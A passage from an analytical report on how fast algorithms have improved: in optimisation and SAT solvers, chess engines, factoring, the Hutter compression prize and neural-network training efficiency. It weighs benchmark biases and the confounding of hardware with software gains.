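Including them requires a rule for unfinished runs. If the new solver takes 100 seconds and the old one never finishes, a one-hour limit counts this as a 36-fold gain and a 24-hour limit as an 864-fold gain. Some benchmarks also penalise a failure by counting it as ten or a hundred times the limit. Koch and colleagues calculated the average for MIPLIB 2017 under each rule:

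| An unfinished run counts as | One-hour limit | 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| the time limit | 37 | 335 |
| 10 times the limit | 226 | 1,647 |
| 100 times the limit | 1,374 | 8,125 |

The programs and problems are the same throughout, so a company could choose almost any figure. Koch and colleagues therefore report the 50-fold gain and the newly solvable problems separately.

The share of newly solvable problems, 62 percent, is also biased, because the organisers of MIPLIB 2017 admitted a problem to this benchmark set only if at least one solver of the time could finish it within four hours. Problems that are still unsolved were therefore mostly left out. Five problems from the 2003 edition of the library remained unsolved when Koch and colleagues wrote, despite considerable effort.

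Direct comparisons show no clear slowdown in solver improvement before 2020. Lodi's gives 30 percent a year, and the table's first row gives between 20 and 34 percent, depending on the limit. By contrast, Bixby's 90 percent a year up to 2007 and Koch and colleagues' 22 percent a year after 2001 together suggest a steep slowdown.

### New satisfiability solvers on a 1999 computer

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran three modern solvers on a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz Pentium III, and three old solvers on a 2019 computer. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems. The table gives the number of problems solved, including results for the old solvers on the old computer and the modern solvers on the new one.

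| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

New solvers on the old computer solved 94 problems on average, and old solvers on the new computer solved 80. Each group solved 124 problems in total, counting every problem that at least one of its solvers finished. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware.

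Better hardware and better algorithms also reinforced each other. On the newer computer, the old solvers finished 27 more problems on average, and the new ones finished 97 more. This may be partly because programmers now write for modern machines. MapleSat19 won the 2019 solver competition but came last of the three modern solvers on the old computer, and the researchers suspect that tuning to newer hardware contributed.

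The result depends heavily on the starting date. Grasp already used clause learning, so the comparison begins after one of the field's largest advances. SATO, a solver from 2000 that the researchers left out of the main comparison, solved only 19 problems on the 2019 computer. With three old solvers like SATO, the comparison would have strongly favored software.

Three programs by Donald Knuth measure that advance more directly, because he wrote them all in the same style and without hardware tricks. On the 2019 computer, his version of the older search method solved 4 problems and his clause-learning version solved 98. Simplifying the problems beforehand let the older method solve 45, so clause learning was not the only advance that mattered.

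The choice of problems probably favours the modern solvers, because the problems come from competitions up to 2013 and developers have often used this collection for tuning. The number of problems solved also can't be converted simply into a speed-up, so the experiment gives no yearly rate of improvement.

Bixby posed the same choice for mixed-integer programs in 2015. He estimated that a current solver on a 1991 machine would be about 400 times faster than a 1991 solver on a current machine. He probably based this on his chained total of a 1.1-million-fold software speedup, which would imply a hardware speedup of about 2,750-fold. Replacing the CPLEX part of that total with Lodi's 67.9 reduces the software speedup to about 2,600-fold, roughly equal to the hardware speedup.

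### Smaller gains since 2022

Recent releases of Gurobi have brought much smaller gains. METR lists speed-ups of 13, 8.6, 13.1 and 0.6 percent for the annual releases from 2022 to 2025, on the same machine and models. The last figure, which would mean that progress had almost stopped, is probably a mistake. Gurobi's *More Speed, More Ways to Solve* gives 0.6 percent as version 13.0's gain on linear programs and 8.2 percent as its gain on mixed-integer programs. The 13.1 percent for version 12.0 matches the mixed-integer figure in Gurobi's *Global MINLP Optimality, Plus More Performance Improvements*. METR says that AI agents collected its data and that mistakes probably remain.

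With the corrected figure, the four releases together made the solver 1.5 times as fast, a gain of about 11 percent a year. Between 2009 and 2015, each step in Bixby's list of Gurobi releases increased speed by at least 30 percent, and several more than doubled it. The last two releases did better on models that take more than 100 seconds, gaining 18.9 and 15.9 percent, but this is still far below the earlier pace. The figures for both periods come from the company's own comparisons between releases, so a change of method is unlikely to explain the whole slowdown.

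Gains in linear programming slowed as well. In 2020, Gurobi reported that version 9.1 of its solver sped up three standard methods by 15 to 29 percent. Version 12.0 sped up the same three by 2.2 to 4.4 percent.

Koch and colleagues had expected diminishing returns, because each new idea helped a smaller share of problems. But one company's releases cannot show how fast the best available solver is improving. According to *An overview of mathematical programming solvers*, several Chinese solvers that first appeared between 2019 and 2024 have ranked among the top performers in public benchmarks.

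Anyone can submit a better solution to an open problem in MIPLIB, so its records cover more than one company's work. METR counted hundreds of improved solutions across 28 updates. The largest numbers came in late 2019 and early 2020, and the rate has not risen since. Contributors can use any amount of computing power, so the improvements reflect effort and hardware as well as algorithms.

The newest version on Gurobi's support page is 13.0.1, a January 2026 update to the 2025 release. The annual series therefore has no new major release to test for an effect of AI in 2026. A 30 percent gain in the next major release would be exceptional by recent standards but would have been ordinary ten years earlier.

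### The series on one yearly scale

| Comparison | Years | Total gain | Yearly gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPLEX, chained (Bixby) | 1991–2007 | 29,530 | 90% | 13 months |
| CPLEX, direct (Lodi) | 1991–2007 | 67.9 | 30% | 2.6 years |
| CPLEX, direct (Achterberg and Wunderling) | 2002–2012 | 4.71 | 17% | 4.5 years |
| Best mixed-integer solvers (Koch and colleagues) | 2001–2020 | 50 | 22% | 3.5 years |
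| Best linear solvers (Koch and colleagues) | 2001–2020 | 9 | 12% | 6.3 years |
| Gurobi, mixed-integer, chained (corrected) | 2021–2025 | 1.5 | 11% | 6.8 years |
| Hardware (Koch and colleagues) | 2001–2020 | 20 | 16% | 4.6 years |

The rates are calculated from the totals, with Koch and colleagues' period counted as twenty years, as in their paper. All the rows except hardware describe software.

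The rows are not fully comparable because they use different problems and different rules for unfinished runs. Koch and colleagues also choose the best of several solvers, while the others each follow one product. A slow release by one company would lower that company's series but would not affect a best-of-all series if a rival did better.

Vendor figures need particular caution. Bixby led Gurobi when he published his series, and *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* points out that he had a reason to show large gains. His figure for the speed-up from Gurobi 1.0 to 5.0 also fell over time, from 16.2 in 2012 to 12.8 in 2015 and 9.3 in his 2017 slides. A change in the test problems could explain the drop, and the later figures are at least less flattering to the company.

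The long-run totals are also inconsistent. Gurobi advertises a 92-fold gain since version 1.1, and its *Unmatched Performance*, apparently an earlier edition of the same page, gives 84-fold. But if Grötschel's 6.4-million-fold total for 1991 to 2023 includes the 29,530-fold gain from CPLEX, Gurobi's share must be about 217-fold. The lower figures may come from a direct comparison with the first version, which would cap the measured gain on problems that version could not finish. A baseline from these totals is uncertain by at least a factor of two.

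The choice of test problems can also raise the measured gain. Bixby removed 559 easy models, on which newer versions had little room to improve. Koch and colleagues left out problems too quick to time accurately and problems the new solvers could not finish in six hours. The second exclusion removes cases with no visible progress. Test libraries also tend to collect problems that are hard for existing solvers, while users avoid writing models that no current solver can handle.

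Developers tune their solvers to the public libraries of test problems. Koch and colleagues say this happened extensively with the 2010 and 2017 editions of MIPLIB, which probably makes newer solvers look better than they would on unfamiliar problems. They added three large models from their own energy research to the linear tests because those models had never appeared in a benchmark. Gurobi tests on an internal library of more than 10,000 models, so tuning to a few problems helps less, but outsiders cannot repeat the test.

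### Linear programs on graphics chips

One recent advance in linear programming is closely tied to hardware. As of 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used graphics chips. These chips are best at doing the same simple calculation on large blocks of numbers, while standard solvers work with tables that are almost all zeros.

First-order methods suit the chips better. Gurobi 13.0 uses one called the primal-dual hybrid gradient method, which keeps a trial plan and a trial price for each resource. In the workshop example, it would increase the planned output of any item whose profit exceeds the cost of its labour and planks at the current prices, and reduce the output of any item whose profit is below that cost. It would then raise the price of any resource the plan overuses, lower the price of any it underuses, and repeat. The prices settle at $7.50 an hour for labour and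 $5 a plank. At those prices, the labour and planks for each item cost exactly as much as its profit, which is $50 for a clock and $40 for a bench.

Each round of a first-order method mainly multiplies the table of constraints by a list of numbers, which a graphics chip can split into many parallel calculations. Standard methods have to solve systems of equations, which are harder to divide up. However, first-order methods may need many rounds to reach high accuracy. Gurobi recommends its version for extremely large linear programs, especially where low accuracy is enough, and its support for graphics chips is still in beta.

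The 0.6 percent average for linear programs in the same release does not reflect this change. Tests on a fixed machine also measure it poorly, because the new method loses much of its advantage on an ordinary processor and the old solvers cannot run at all on a graphics chip. Gurobi supports the new method on both kinds of chip, so running it on each would at least show how much of the gain depends on the hardware.

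## Long-run records in chess, factoring and compression

Performance records go back to the 1960s for chess programs and the 1970s for factoring, further than reruns of old software. But each record reflects both the software and the hardware of its day, so researchers have to separate their effects afterwards. Grace (2013) tried to do this in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* for satisfiability, game playing, factoring, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning.

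### Subtracting the hardware

Grace estimated algorithmic progress in a field by subtracting what faster machines should have contributed from the total progress. For example, if machines account for a factor of 100 in a 1,000-fold gain, hardware contributed 6.6 doublings and algorithms contributed 3.3, half as many.

She concluded that algorithmic gains across the fields were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as hardware gains, which means algorithms produced between a third and a half of all progress. Most of the progress was incremental and formed fairly smooth curves over several years, although single years varied a lot.

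This range is less certain than it looks because it depends mainly on the games, the simulations and the solvers. Grace could not separate hardware gains from software gains in factoring, and her machine learning data are mostly accuracy scores. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats the range "with low confidence" and adds no new evidence.

Grace also warns that people tend to report on problems that improved unusually fast or slowly. Her physics data come from a report arguing for large-scale simulation, and its examples were probably chosen to support that argument. The report also covers simulations of model spin systems, where computers became 1,000 times faster between 1970 and 1995 and better algorithms added a further factor of 10 million.

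Grace's satisfiability data show how much the choice of problems matters. In the solver competitions of 2007 to 2011, performance improved by 5 to 15 percent a year. A researcher's retrospective list includes a problem that took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 2001, although faster machines may explain some of that. The same list includes a problem that no solver from 1994 to 2001 could solve. Grace trusts competitions more because the organisers plan the test before anyone knows the results. She still expects them to exaggerate progress somewhat, since developers work hardest on whatever is easy to measure.

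### Chess ratings and faster machines

An Elo rating measures a player's strength from results against other players. If D is the stronger player's lead in points, and a draw counts as half a win, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A rating lead of 100 points predicts a score of 64 percent, 200 points 76 percent, and 400 points 91 percent. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so ratings from separate lists are not directly comparable.

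The best chess programs gained about 50 points a year over the four decades before Grace's study. To work out how much of that gain came from faster hardware, she needed to know how many points a program gains when its computer becomes twice as fast.

In the 1970s Ken Thompson played versions of his chess machine Belle against each other, changing only how many moves ahead they looked. Each extra level of search added about 200 rating points, up to a rating of 2,000, and fewer beyond that. Searching one level deeper takes about six times the speed, so doubling the speed added about 77 points. Chess programmers' rule of thumb was 60 points per doubling.

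A third estimate comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list. In 2008 the association switched to test machines with processors twice as fast, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system, and ratings rose by 120 points on average. Grace subtracted the likely effects of the extra cores and the operating system, and attributed the remaining 0 to 30 points to the faster processor.

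The table converts these estimates into yearly gains, using the hardware baseline of one doubling every 2.5 years.

| Evidence | Elo points per doubling of speed | Points per year from hardware | Share of a 50-point yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belle experiments | 77 | 31 | 62% |
| Programmers' rule of thumb | 60 | 24 | 48% |
| Swedish list, 2008 | 0–30 | 0–12 | 0–24% |

Grace's estimate that hardware produced about half the progress in chess is therefore plausible but weakly supported, and she calls the evidence very noisy.

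Chess ratings can also shift because the hardware or the rating method changed, and anyone looking for a change of pace has to rule out such effects first. On the Swedish list, a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead just as the hardware changed, and the two together produced one large jump. Two other lists jumped at about the same time without new hardware, which suggests that the program caused much of the Swedish jump. On one of those two lists, the top programs all lost about 200 points at the start of 2012. Programs do not get worse with age, so the list's method must have changed.

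Grace found a similar result for Go. Programs improved by about one stone (one step of handicap) a year over three decades, and hardware again seemed to account for about half of the improvement. Progress was less regular in the Ing Challenge, a contest against strong young players. The handicap at which a program could win fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year, then did not change during another three-year period.

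### Stockfish on a fixed machine

A better chess series comes from an independent tester, who has played each development version of Stockfish 20,000 times against Stockfish 15, on the same machine with the same time limit. According to METR, the program gained about 675 Elo points between 2013 and 2026, or around 50 a year, with no sign of acceleration. By the Elo formula, the newest version would score about 98 percent against the oldest.

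Grace also found a rate of fifty points a year, but for software and hardware together. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because the two rates are on different scales, and matches between versions of the same program are known to exaggerate gains. If doubling speed is worth 70 points, improvements to Stockfish's algorithms halved the computation needed for a given strength about every 16 months. That is faster than the hardware baseline, but the 70-point figure is uncertain.

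As in linear programming, a stall in chess was a poor predictor of later progress. Grace saw almost no progress on the rating lists between the 2008 jump and her 2013 study, but Stockfish's long run of gains began that year.

A chess program searches through possible moves and scores the positions it reaches. In 2020 Stockfish's developers replaced its human-written scoring rules with a small neural network that runs on an ordinary processor. This change should be a good test for a jump. A gain of 100 points from it would equal two average years of progress, but only 15 percent of the 13-year total. The total and the yearly average would be the same whether the network added 20 points or 200, so we can't tell from them whether it caused a jump.

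Hardware also matters here because developers train such a network on very large numbers of positions before anyone plays a game with it. A test on a fixed playing machine leaves out that computation, so the whole gain appears to come from software.

### Better on any machine, or only on bigger ones?

Newer programs may also win partly because their authors wrote them for bigger computers. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, a post that offered prizes for experiments, separates three causes of progress: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. It proposes two matches:

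1. Run the old program on its original hardware, and find how little computation the new program needs to beat it.
2. Run the new program on modern hardware, and find how much computation the old program needs to beat it.

In the post's invented example, the new program wins with 1 percent of the old computer's power, so it is 100 times better at the task its predecessor was written for. In the second match, the old program needs 10,000 times the new computer's power, which gives a factor of 10,000. The additional factor of 100 comes from adaptation. A single figure for "software progress" could fall anywhere between 100 and 10,000, depending on the test machine.

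A researcher named Hippke tried versions of both matches, which Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) cite in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. Hippke found that a modern program on a 100 MHz personal computer from 1994 would have matched Garry Kasparov, the world champion. IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer that examined 200 million positions a second, first beat him in a game in 1996. Hippke also found that old programs became much stronger on modern hardware. The first result is good evidence that much of the progress was not adaptation, since the modern program was better even on a slow machine.

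Neural networks may be an exception. Hippke found that Leela, a chess program built around a neural network, gains slightly more than traditional programs from extra computation and loses more strength when it has less. A commenter on the post made the stronger claim that in Go, a modern network running on a single processor core with almost no search reaches a level that the old programs could not reach even on large clusters. He credits hardware that made neural networks practical, because the search methods are old.

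Hippke estimated in the same discussion that software produced about 70 percent of the gain in chess over 25 years and hardware 30 percent. He supported this with a rough calculation in which software added 700 points to Stockfish in about eight years and faster hardware added 375. He put hardware growth at 400-fold but presumably meant 40-fold, since 375 points at his rate of 70 per doubling corresponds to about 40-fold. His 700 points in eight years is also hard to reconcile with METR's 675 in thirteen, unless the two series use different scales or progress almost stopped after 2021. At METR's rate of 50 points a year, software's share drops to about half, which matches Grace's estimate.

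### How much computing power explains

Thompson and colleagues attribute far more of the progress to computing power. In data from chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, they found that computing power explained 49 to 94 percent of the variation in performance. The last column of the table gives their results for changes from one observation to the next instead of overall levels.

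| Field | Effect of 10 times the computing power | Variation explained, levels | Variation explained, changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 3% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 24% |
| Temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | error lower by about 0.3 °F | 73–94% | 0–37% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 95% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 18% |

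The chess figure of 242 points is equivalent to 73 per doubling, close to the Belle result.

The explained share can overstate how much progress hardware caused. Computing power and algorithms both improved over the decades, so a calculation that includes only computing power credits it with anything else that rose at the same time. Comparing changes in computing power with changes in performance reduces this problem, and the explained share for chess then falls almost to zero. Thompson and colleagues point out that this is a demanding test, because programmers may need years to make full use of new hardware. The protein folding result still holds in this test, but it rests on only four changes.

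They defend the causal claim with engineering evidence instead. For example, weather agencies test whether a longer calculation improves a forecast before they buy a bigger computer. This is convincing evidence that computing power helps, but it does not show how much of past progress came from computing power.

They also count some software gains as hardware gains, in two ways. First, their share for computing power implicitly includes the algorithm changes needed to use it, which the chess post counts separately as adaptation. Second, they measure computing power in chess by the number of positions a program examines per second, which a programmer can raise on the same hardware by making the code more efficient.

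Grace's range implies that hardware produced between half and two-thirds of progress. The 88 percent for chess is compatible with this because it measures something different and counts more as hardware. It is best read as an upper estimate of hardware's share. That makes the remaining 12 percent a lower estimate for algorithms, and Hippke's 70 percent is near the top of the plausible range.

The measured role of hardware also depends on the period studied. Chess programmers used increasingly expensive machines until Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, and cheaper ones afterwards. A study that starts in 1957 will therefore find a larger role for hardware than one that starts in 2000. In both periods, performance rose steadily only because computing power grew exponentially. If that growth slows, performance on such tasks could improve more slowly even if algorithms keep improving at the same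 rate.

### Factoring: one change of method, then more computation

Factoring a number means finding the primes that multiply to give it. Widely used encryption systems depend on this being hard for large numbers.

The two leading methods of recent decades look for two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by the number N. Take N = 2201. Dividing 47² by 2201 leaves 8, and dividing 49² leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 1,600, or 40². The product 47 × 49 itself leaves 102, so 2201 must divide

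102² − 40² = (102 − 40) × (102 + 40) = 62 × 142

The largest number that divides both 62 and 2201 is 31, and 2201 = 31 × 71.

The trick works because 8 and 200 have only the small prime factors 2 and 5, so they are easy to combine into a square. 48² leaves 103, a prime, which is useless here. The quadratic sieve, which Carl Pomerance devised in 1981, searches for useful remainders among numbers with about half as many digits as N. When N is large, such numbers rarely factor into small primes. The number field sieve, which grew out of an idea John Pollard had in 1988, uses more elaborate number systems to get much smaller candidates.

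Leaving out lower-order terms, the number of steps grows as

- quadratic sieve: e^((ln N)^(1/2) × (ln ln N)^(1/2))
- number field sieve: e^(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

The important change is that the exponent of ln N, a quantity proportional to the number of digits in N, fell from 1/2 to 1/3. Both methods still become much slower as N gets longer, but the number field sieve slows down more gradually.

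| Digits in N | Quadratic sieve, steps | Number field sieve, steps | Gain from the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 7 × 10¹⁵ | none (3 times slower) |
| 200 | 1 × 10²³ | 4 × 10²¹ | 30-fold |
| 250 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 7 × 10²³ | 270-fold |

These figures are only a rough guide, since the omitted terms matter at such sizes. They do show that the new method was no help for the numbers people could factor in the 1980s but became essential for the larger numbers factored later. The 1994 record for general numbers, at 129 digits, used the older method, and the 1996 record, at 130 digits, used the new one.

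Records kept rising without another change of this kind. Grace reports that they grew by about 5.5 digits a year over two decades, while the processor time behind each record increased about 10,000-fold. She could not say how much of the growth came from hardware, but the formula allows a rough estimate. In December 2009 a team factored a 768-bit number, which has 232 digits (Grace gives 222). With 10,000 times less computation, the same method would have reached only about 150 digits. So about 80 of the roughly 110 digits gained since 1990 came from more computation, and the other 30 came from better methods and programs.

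A smooth record curve can therefore hide a period when the growth rate of the best known method stopped improving. People spent longer on each number and used more machines, and Grace notes that no rule prevented this. In February 2020 a team factored RSA-250, a 250-digit number, with the number field sieve on ordinary computers, using about 2,700 years of processor-core time. The number was only 18 digits longer than the record of a decade earlier, a gain of less than two digits a year.

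### Compression under fixed limits

The Hutter Prize limits computation more strictly. Entrants must compress enwik9, the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of Wikipedia, so that a program can restore it exactly. The score is the combined size of the compressed file and the program that restores it. Entries may use one processor core, less than 10 gigabytes of memory and about 50 hours of running time, but no graphics chip.

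The leading programs compress text by predicting it. Storing a symbol takes one bit if the program gave it a probability of 1/2 and four bits if the program gave it 1/16, so better predictions make a smaller file. The program's size counts towards the score, so nobody can win by including a language model of several gigabytes.

In its August 2026 analysis METR said that the leaderboard had not moved since October 2023. That is wrong. The Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, the contest's own page, lists two later records:

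| Date | Program | Total size in bytes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | phda9 (baseline) | 116,673,681 | – |
| May 2021 | starlit | 115,352,938 | 1.1% |
| July 2023 | fast cmix | 114,156,155 | 1.0% |
| February 2024 | fx-cmix | 112,578,322 | 1.4% |
| September 2024 | fx2-cmix | 110,793,128 | 1.6% |

METR may have the year wrong, since *fx2-cmix*, the code page for the latest winner, dates the award to 8 October 2024. With the corrected dates, progress was fastest in 2024, and that year's two records brought the largest reductions in the table.

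The 2024 record still stood in late June 2026, after about 21 months. This pause is ordinary, since gaps of 23 and 26 months preceded the records of 2021 and 2023. In an earlier contest on a smaller file, enwik8, entrants reduced the compressed size by 10 percent between March 2006 and May 2007, but after the record of May 2009 nobody won again until November 2017.

Over the five years in the table, the total size fell by 5 percent, or about 1 percent a year. This rate cannot be compared directly with the yearly rates for solvers, because it measures how much the result improved under a limit on computation, while the solver rates measure how much less computation was needed for the same result. Some of the reduction came from using more of the allowed running time, since the 2019 baseline took about 23 hours and the 2021 winner took about 50.

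The separate *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs on the same file by size alone. Its leader, nncp, uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, and reaches 107,261,318 bytes. That is 3 percent smaller than the prize record, or about three years of progress in the contest. The second-placed program, cmix, takes more than seven days and 31 gigabytes of memory. Without the contest's limits, entrants could therefore immediately beat its record using existing methods.

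The recent records may also come partly from tuning to the test file, enwik9. The changes in fx2-cmix include a new order for the Wikipedia articles and a processing step designed for Wikipedia's format. Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, suspects that recent entries fit enwik9 too closely, unlike PAQ8, an older family of compressors. If so, they would gain less on other text, just as solvers tuned to a public test library gain less on other problems. Running each winner on a different billion bytes of Wikipedia would show how much of the 5 percent carries over.

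## Statistical estimates of progress in training neural networks

The leading text compressor, nncp, relies on a neural network, which is a large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means running examples through the formula and repeatedly adjusting the parameters to reduce the errors. Theorists can prove how many steps a sorting program needs because it either sorts the list or fails, but they can't do the same for a neural network, whose answers are only approximately right. No theory predicts how much training a network needs to reach a given accuracy. Researchers also have no agreed measure of how hard it is to recognise a dog in a photograph, so there is no counterpart to n, the length of the list in sorting.

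Researchers therefore fix a score on a standard test and compare how much computation the methods of different years need to reach it. They count computation in floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers.

### Retraining the image classifiers of 2012 to 2019

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, uses AlexNet as its baseline. This 2012 network, which set off the current wave of interest in neural networks, labels photographs from ImageNet, a public collection. Its five best guesses included the right label for 79.1 percent of the test photographs. Hernandez and Brown compared AlexNet with 15 other designs, mostly by training them from public code, and noted when each one reached that score.

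AlexNet needed 90 passes through the training images, at 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 4 passes at 0.39 billion. The gain is therefore

(90 × 0.77) / (4 × 0.39) ≈ 44

| Network | Year | Gain over AlexNet | Gain over the previous best |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 4.3-fold | 4.3-fold |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 11-fold | 2.6-fold |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 21-fold | 1.9-fold |
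| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 25-fold | 1.2-fold |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 44-fold | 1.8-fold |

Hernandez and Brown estimated that the compute needed to train a neural network to a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months. That is an efficiency gain of 68 percent a year, close to the long-run rate of 63 percent for mixed-integer solvers. Progress was uneven. GoogLeNet brought the largest gain, and no other design they tested beat it until 2017.

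Machine translation improved faster. In 2017, the transformer matched a 2014 system with 61 times less computation. This is equivalent to halving the computation needed every six months, but the estimate compares only two systems, so it is better evidence of the size of one jump than of a rate the field could sustain.

Hernandez and Brown think 44-fold is too low. Later designers were aiming for higher scores than AlexNet's, and the estimate starts from AlexNet, so it leaves out whatever AlexNet itself contributed. They suggest that counting capabilities achieved for the first time could add another factor of 100 or more. The argument is reasonable, but they have no measurement to support the factor of 100.

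### How the target changes the rate

AlexNet reached 78.8 percent accuracy after 62 passes through the training data, and the remaining 28 passes added 0.3 points. If its designers had stopped after 62 passes, Hernandez and Brown would have reported a 30-fold gain instead of a 44-fold gain.

An invented example shows how much the target matters. Suppose an old method has an error rate of 20% + 20%/C, where C is the amount of computation, and a method from two years later has one of 10% + 20%/C.

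| Target error | Computation, old method | Computation, new method | Gain | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2 | 1 | 2-fold | 24 months |
| 22% | 10 | 1.7 | 6-fold | 9 months |
| 20.1% | 200 | 2 | 101-fold | 3.6 months |
| 19% | impossible | 2.2 | unlimited | – |

Every row compares the same two methods in the same two years. The measured rate of progress rises without bound as the target approaches the old method's limit.

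Real image classifiers show the same pattern. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated the halving time for several accuracy targets, counting only a network's first guess. It was 7.7 months at 60 percent accuracy, 6.7 months at 80 percent, 5.4 months at 84 percent and 0.67 months at 88 percent. The last figure would mean a 250,000-fold gain every year, and no field discovers methods that fast. The estimate is so short because older networks could not get near 88 percent.

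Erdil and Besiroglu also attribute Hernandez and Brown's slower rate to the low accuracy of AlexNet, which is right on its first guess about 63 percent of the time. But near that level, they still find a halving time of less than eight months, compared with Hernandez and Brown's 16. Most of the disagreement must come from the two studies' different networks and methods.

### Effective compute

Measuring progress against a single target leaves most of the available data unused, so later studies fit one formula to many networks at once. They rely on effective compute, the amount of computation a base year's methods would have needed to get the same result. It equals the computation a training run uses multiplied by the gain from better methods since the base year. Hernandez and Brown, for example, estimated that the largest training runs used 300,000 times as much computation in 2018 as in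 2012. With methods 25 times as efficient, effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold.

Erdil and Besiroglu extended a collection of 124 published ImageNet networks and fitted a formula in which accuracy depends on effective compute and on a similar quantity for training data. The halving time follows from two fitted numbers:

halving time = ln 2 × (effect of more computation) / (effect of one more year)

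The central values are 0.154 and 0.159, which give a halving time of about eight months. Repeating the fit on resampled data gives an average of nine months, with a 95 percent interval from 4 to 25 months. The interval is wide because both values are uncertain. The effect of a year could be anywhere from 0.028 to 0.212, and dividing by a number close to zero produces a very long halving time.

### The scaling law for language models

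*Algorithmic progress in language models* applies the same approach to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. A language model predicts the next word of a text, and its loss, L, measures how little probability it gave to the words that actually came next. The study starts from a scaling law, an empirical formula for how the loss falls as models grow:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain however large both became, and A, B, α and β are constants. To bring in better methods, the researchers let each parameter and each word count for more every year:

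N_eff = N × e^(g(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(h(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication, Y₀ a base year, and g and h are the yearly rates of improvement. Training takes about C = 6ND operations, so effective compute is

C_eff = 6 × N_eff × D_eff = C × e^((g + h)(Y − Y₀))

Effective compute doubles every ln 2/(g + h) years. The central estimates, g = 0.06 and h = 0.90, give a doubling time of about 8.7 months. The reported median, from resampled data, is 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that median, the computation needed to reach a given loss fell 2.7-fold a year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 6.4-fold.

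Only the sum of g and h is reasonably stable. Neither differs significantly from zero individually, because raising one and lowering the other gives almost the same predicted losses. The final formula also drops E, which could not be estimated reliably from the data. The researchers tried about 90 versions, and pooling the ten best gave a median of 7.8 months and a wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6 months.

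Measured against fixed targets, the computation needed to match three well-known models halved every 14.9 months for Megatron-LM, 5.9 months for GPT-2 and 6.9 months for Gopher. The loss ranges for Megatron-LM and GPT-2 overlap, so the limits of older methods can hardly explain the large gap between their halving times. The more likely cause is that very few models have both a comparable loss and a known amount of training computation.

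### The 22,000-fold figure

The study's best-known number is an extrapolation. If the trend held from 2014 to 2023, better methods had the same effect as 22,000 times more computation. Actual computation grew about a million-fold over the same period, so effective compute, the product of the two, would have grown about 22 billion-fold.

Because gains compound, the total is very sensitive to the rate. A halving every 8.4 months gives a 7,400-fold gain over nine years and a 20,000-fold gain over ten. The ends of the 95 percent interval for the halving time give gains of about 190-fold and 17 million-fold over nine years.

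Nobody has observed a gain of this size. *Algorithmic progress in language models* acknowledges that its data contain no gain of even 10,000-fold. This is understandable, since hardly anyone in 2014 trained a language model on a very large budget. The extrapolation also assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of computation at every scale, but one of the study's own calculations suggests otherwise. A better rule for dividing computation between parameters and training text, published in 2022, reduces the computation needed 1.75-fold for a model the size of GPT-2 and 4-fold for the much larger PaLM. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues from experiments that growth in computation may explain most of the measured gain.

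### Computation and methods grew together

The most serious weakness of these fits is the one already seen in chess: computation grew in the same years as methods improved. Suppose the best score on some test rises by 10 points a year while computation grows fourfold a year. An analyst has to decide how many of the 10 points came from computation:

- If a fourfold increase is worth 8 points, methods added 2, which is equivalent to 4^(2/8), or 1.4 times the computation.
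- If a fourfold increase is worth 4 points, methods added 6, which is equivalent to 4^(6/4), or 8 times the computation.

Both explanations fit the record. Only models that depart from the trend can help distinguish them, such as a small model from a late year or a very large one from an early year. Very large early models are rare because few people could pay for them. Small late models are more common, but many were trained on the outputs of larger models, and the usual count leaves out the computation those larger models used.

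The formula for language models also assumes that every laboratory had equally good methods in any given year. *The least understood driver of AI progress* accepts that this is clearly false. One of the study's authors wrote the essay for the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. It cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that the assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times lower. With updated data, the 95 percent interval has widened to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year.

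All these fits also count better training text as a better method, so a company that pays experts to write better examples will appear to have improved its algorithms. The essay attributes most of the measured progress to data, and therefore uses the term "software progress".

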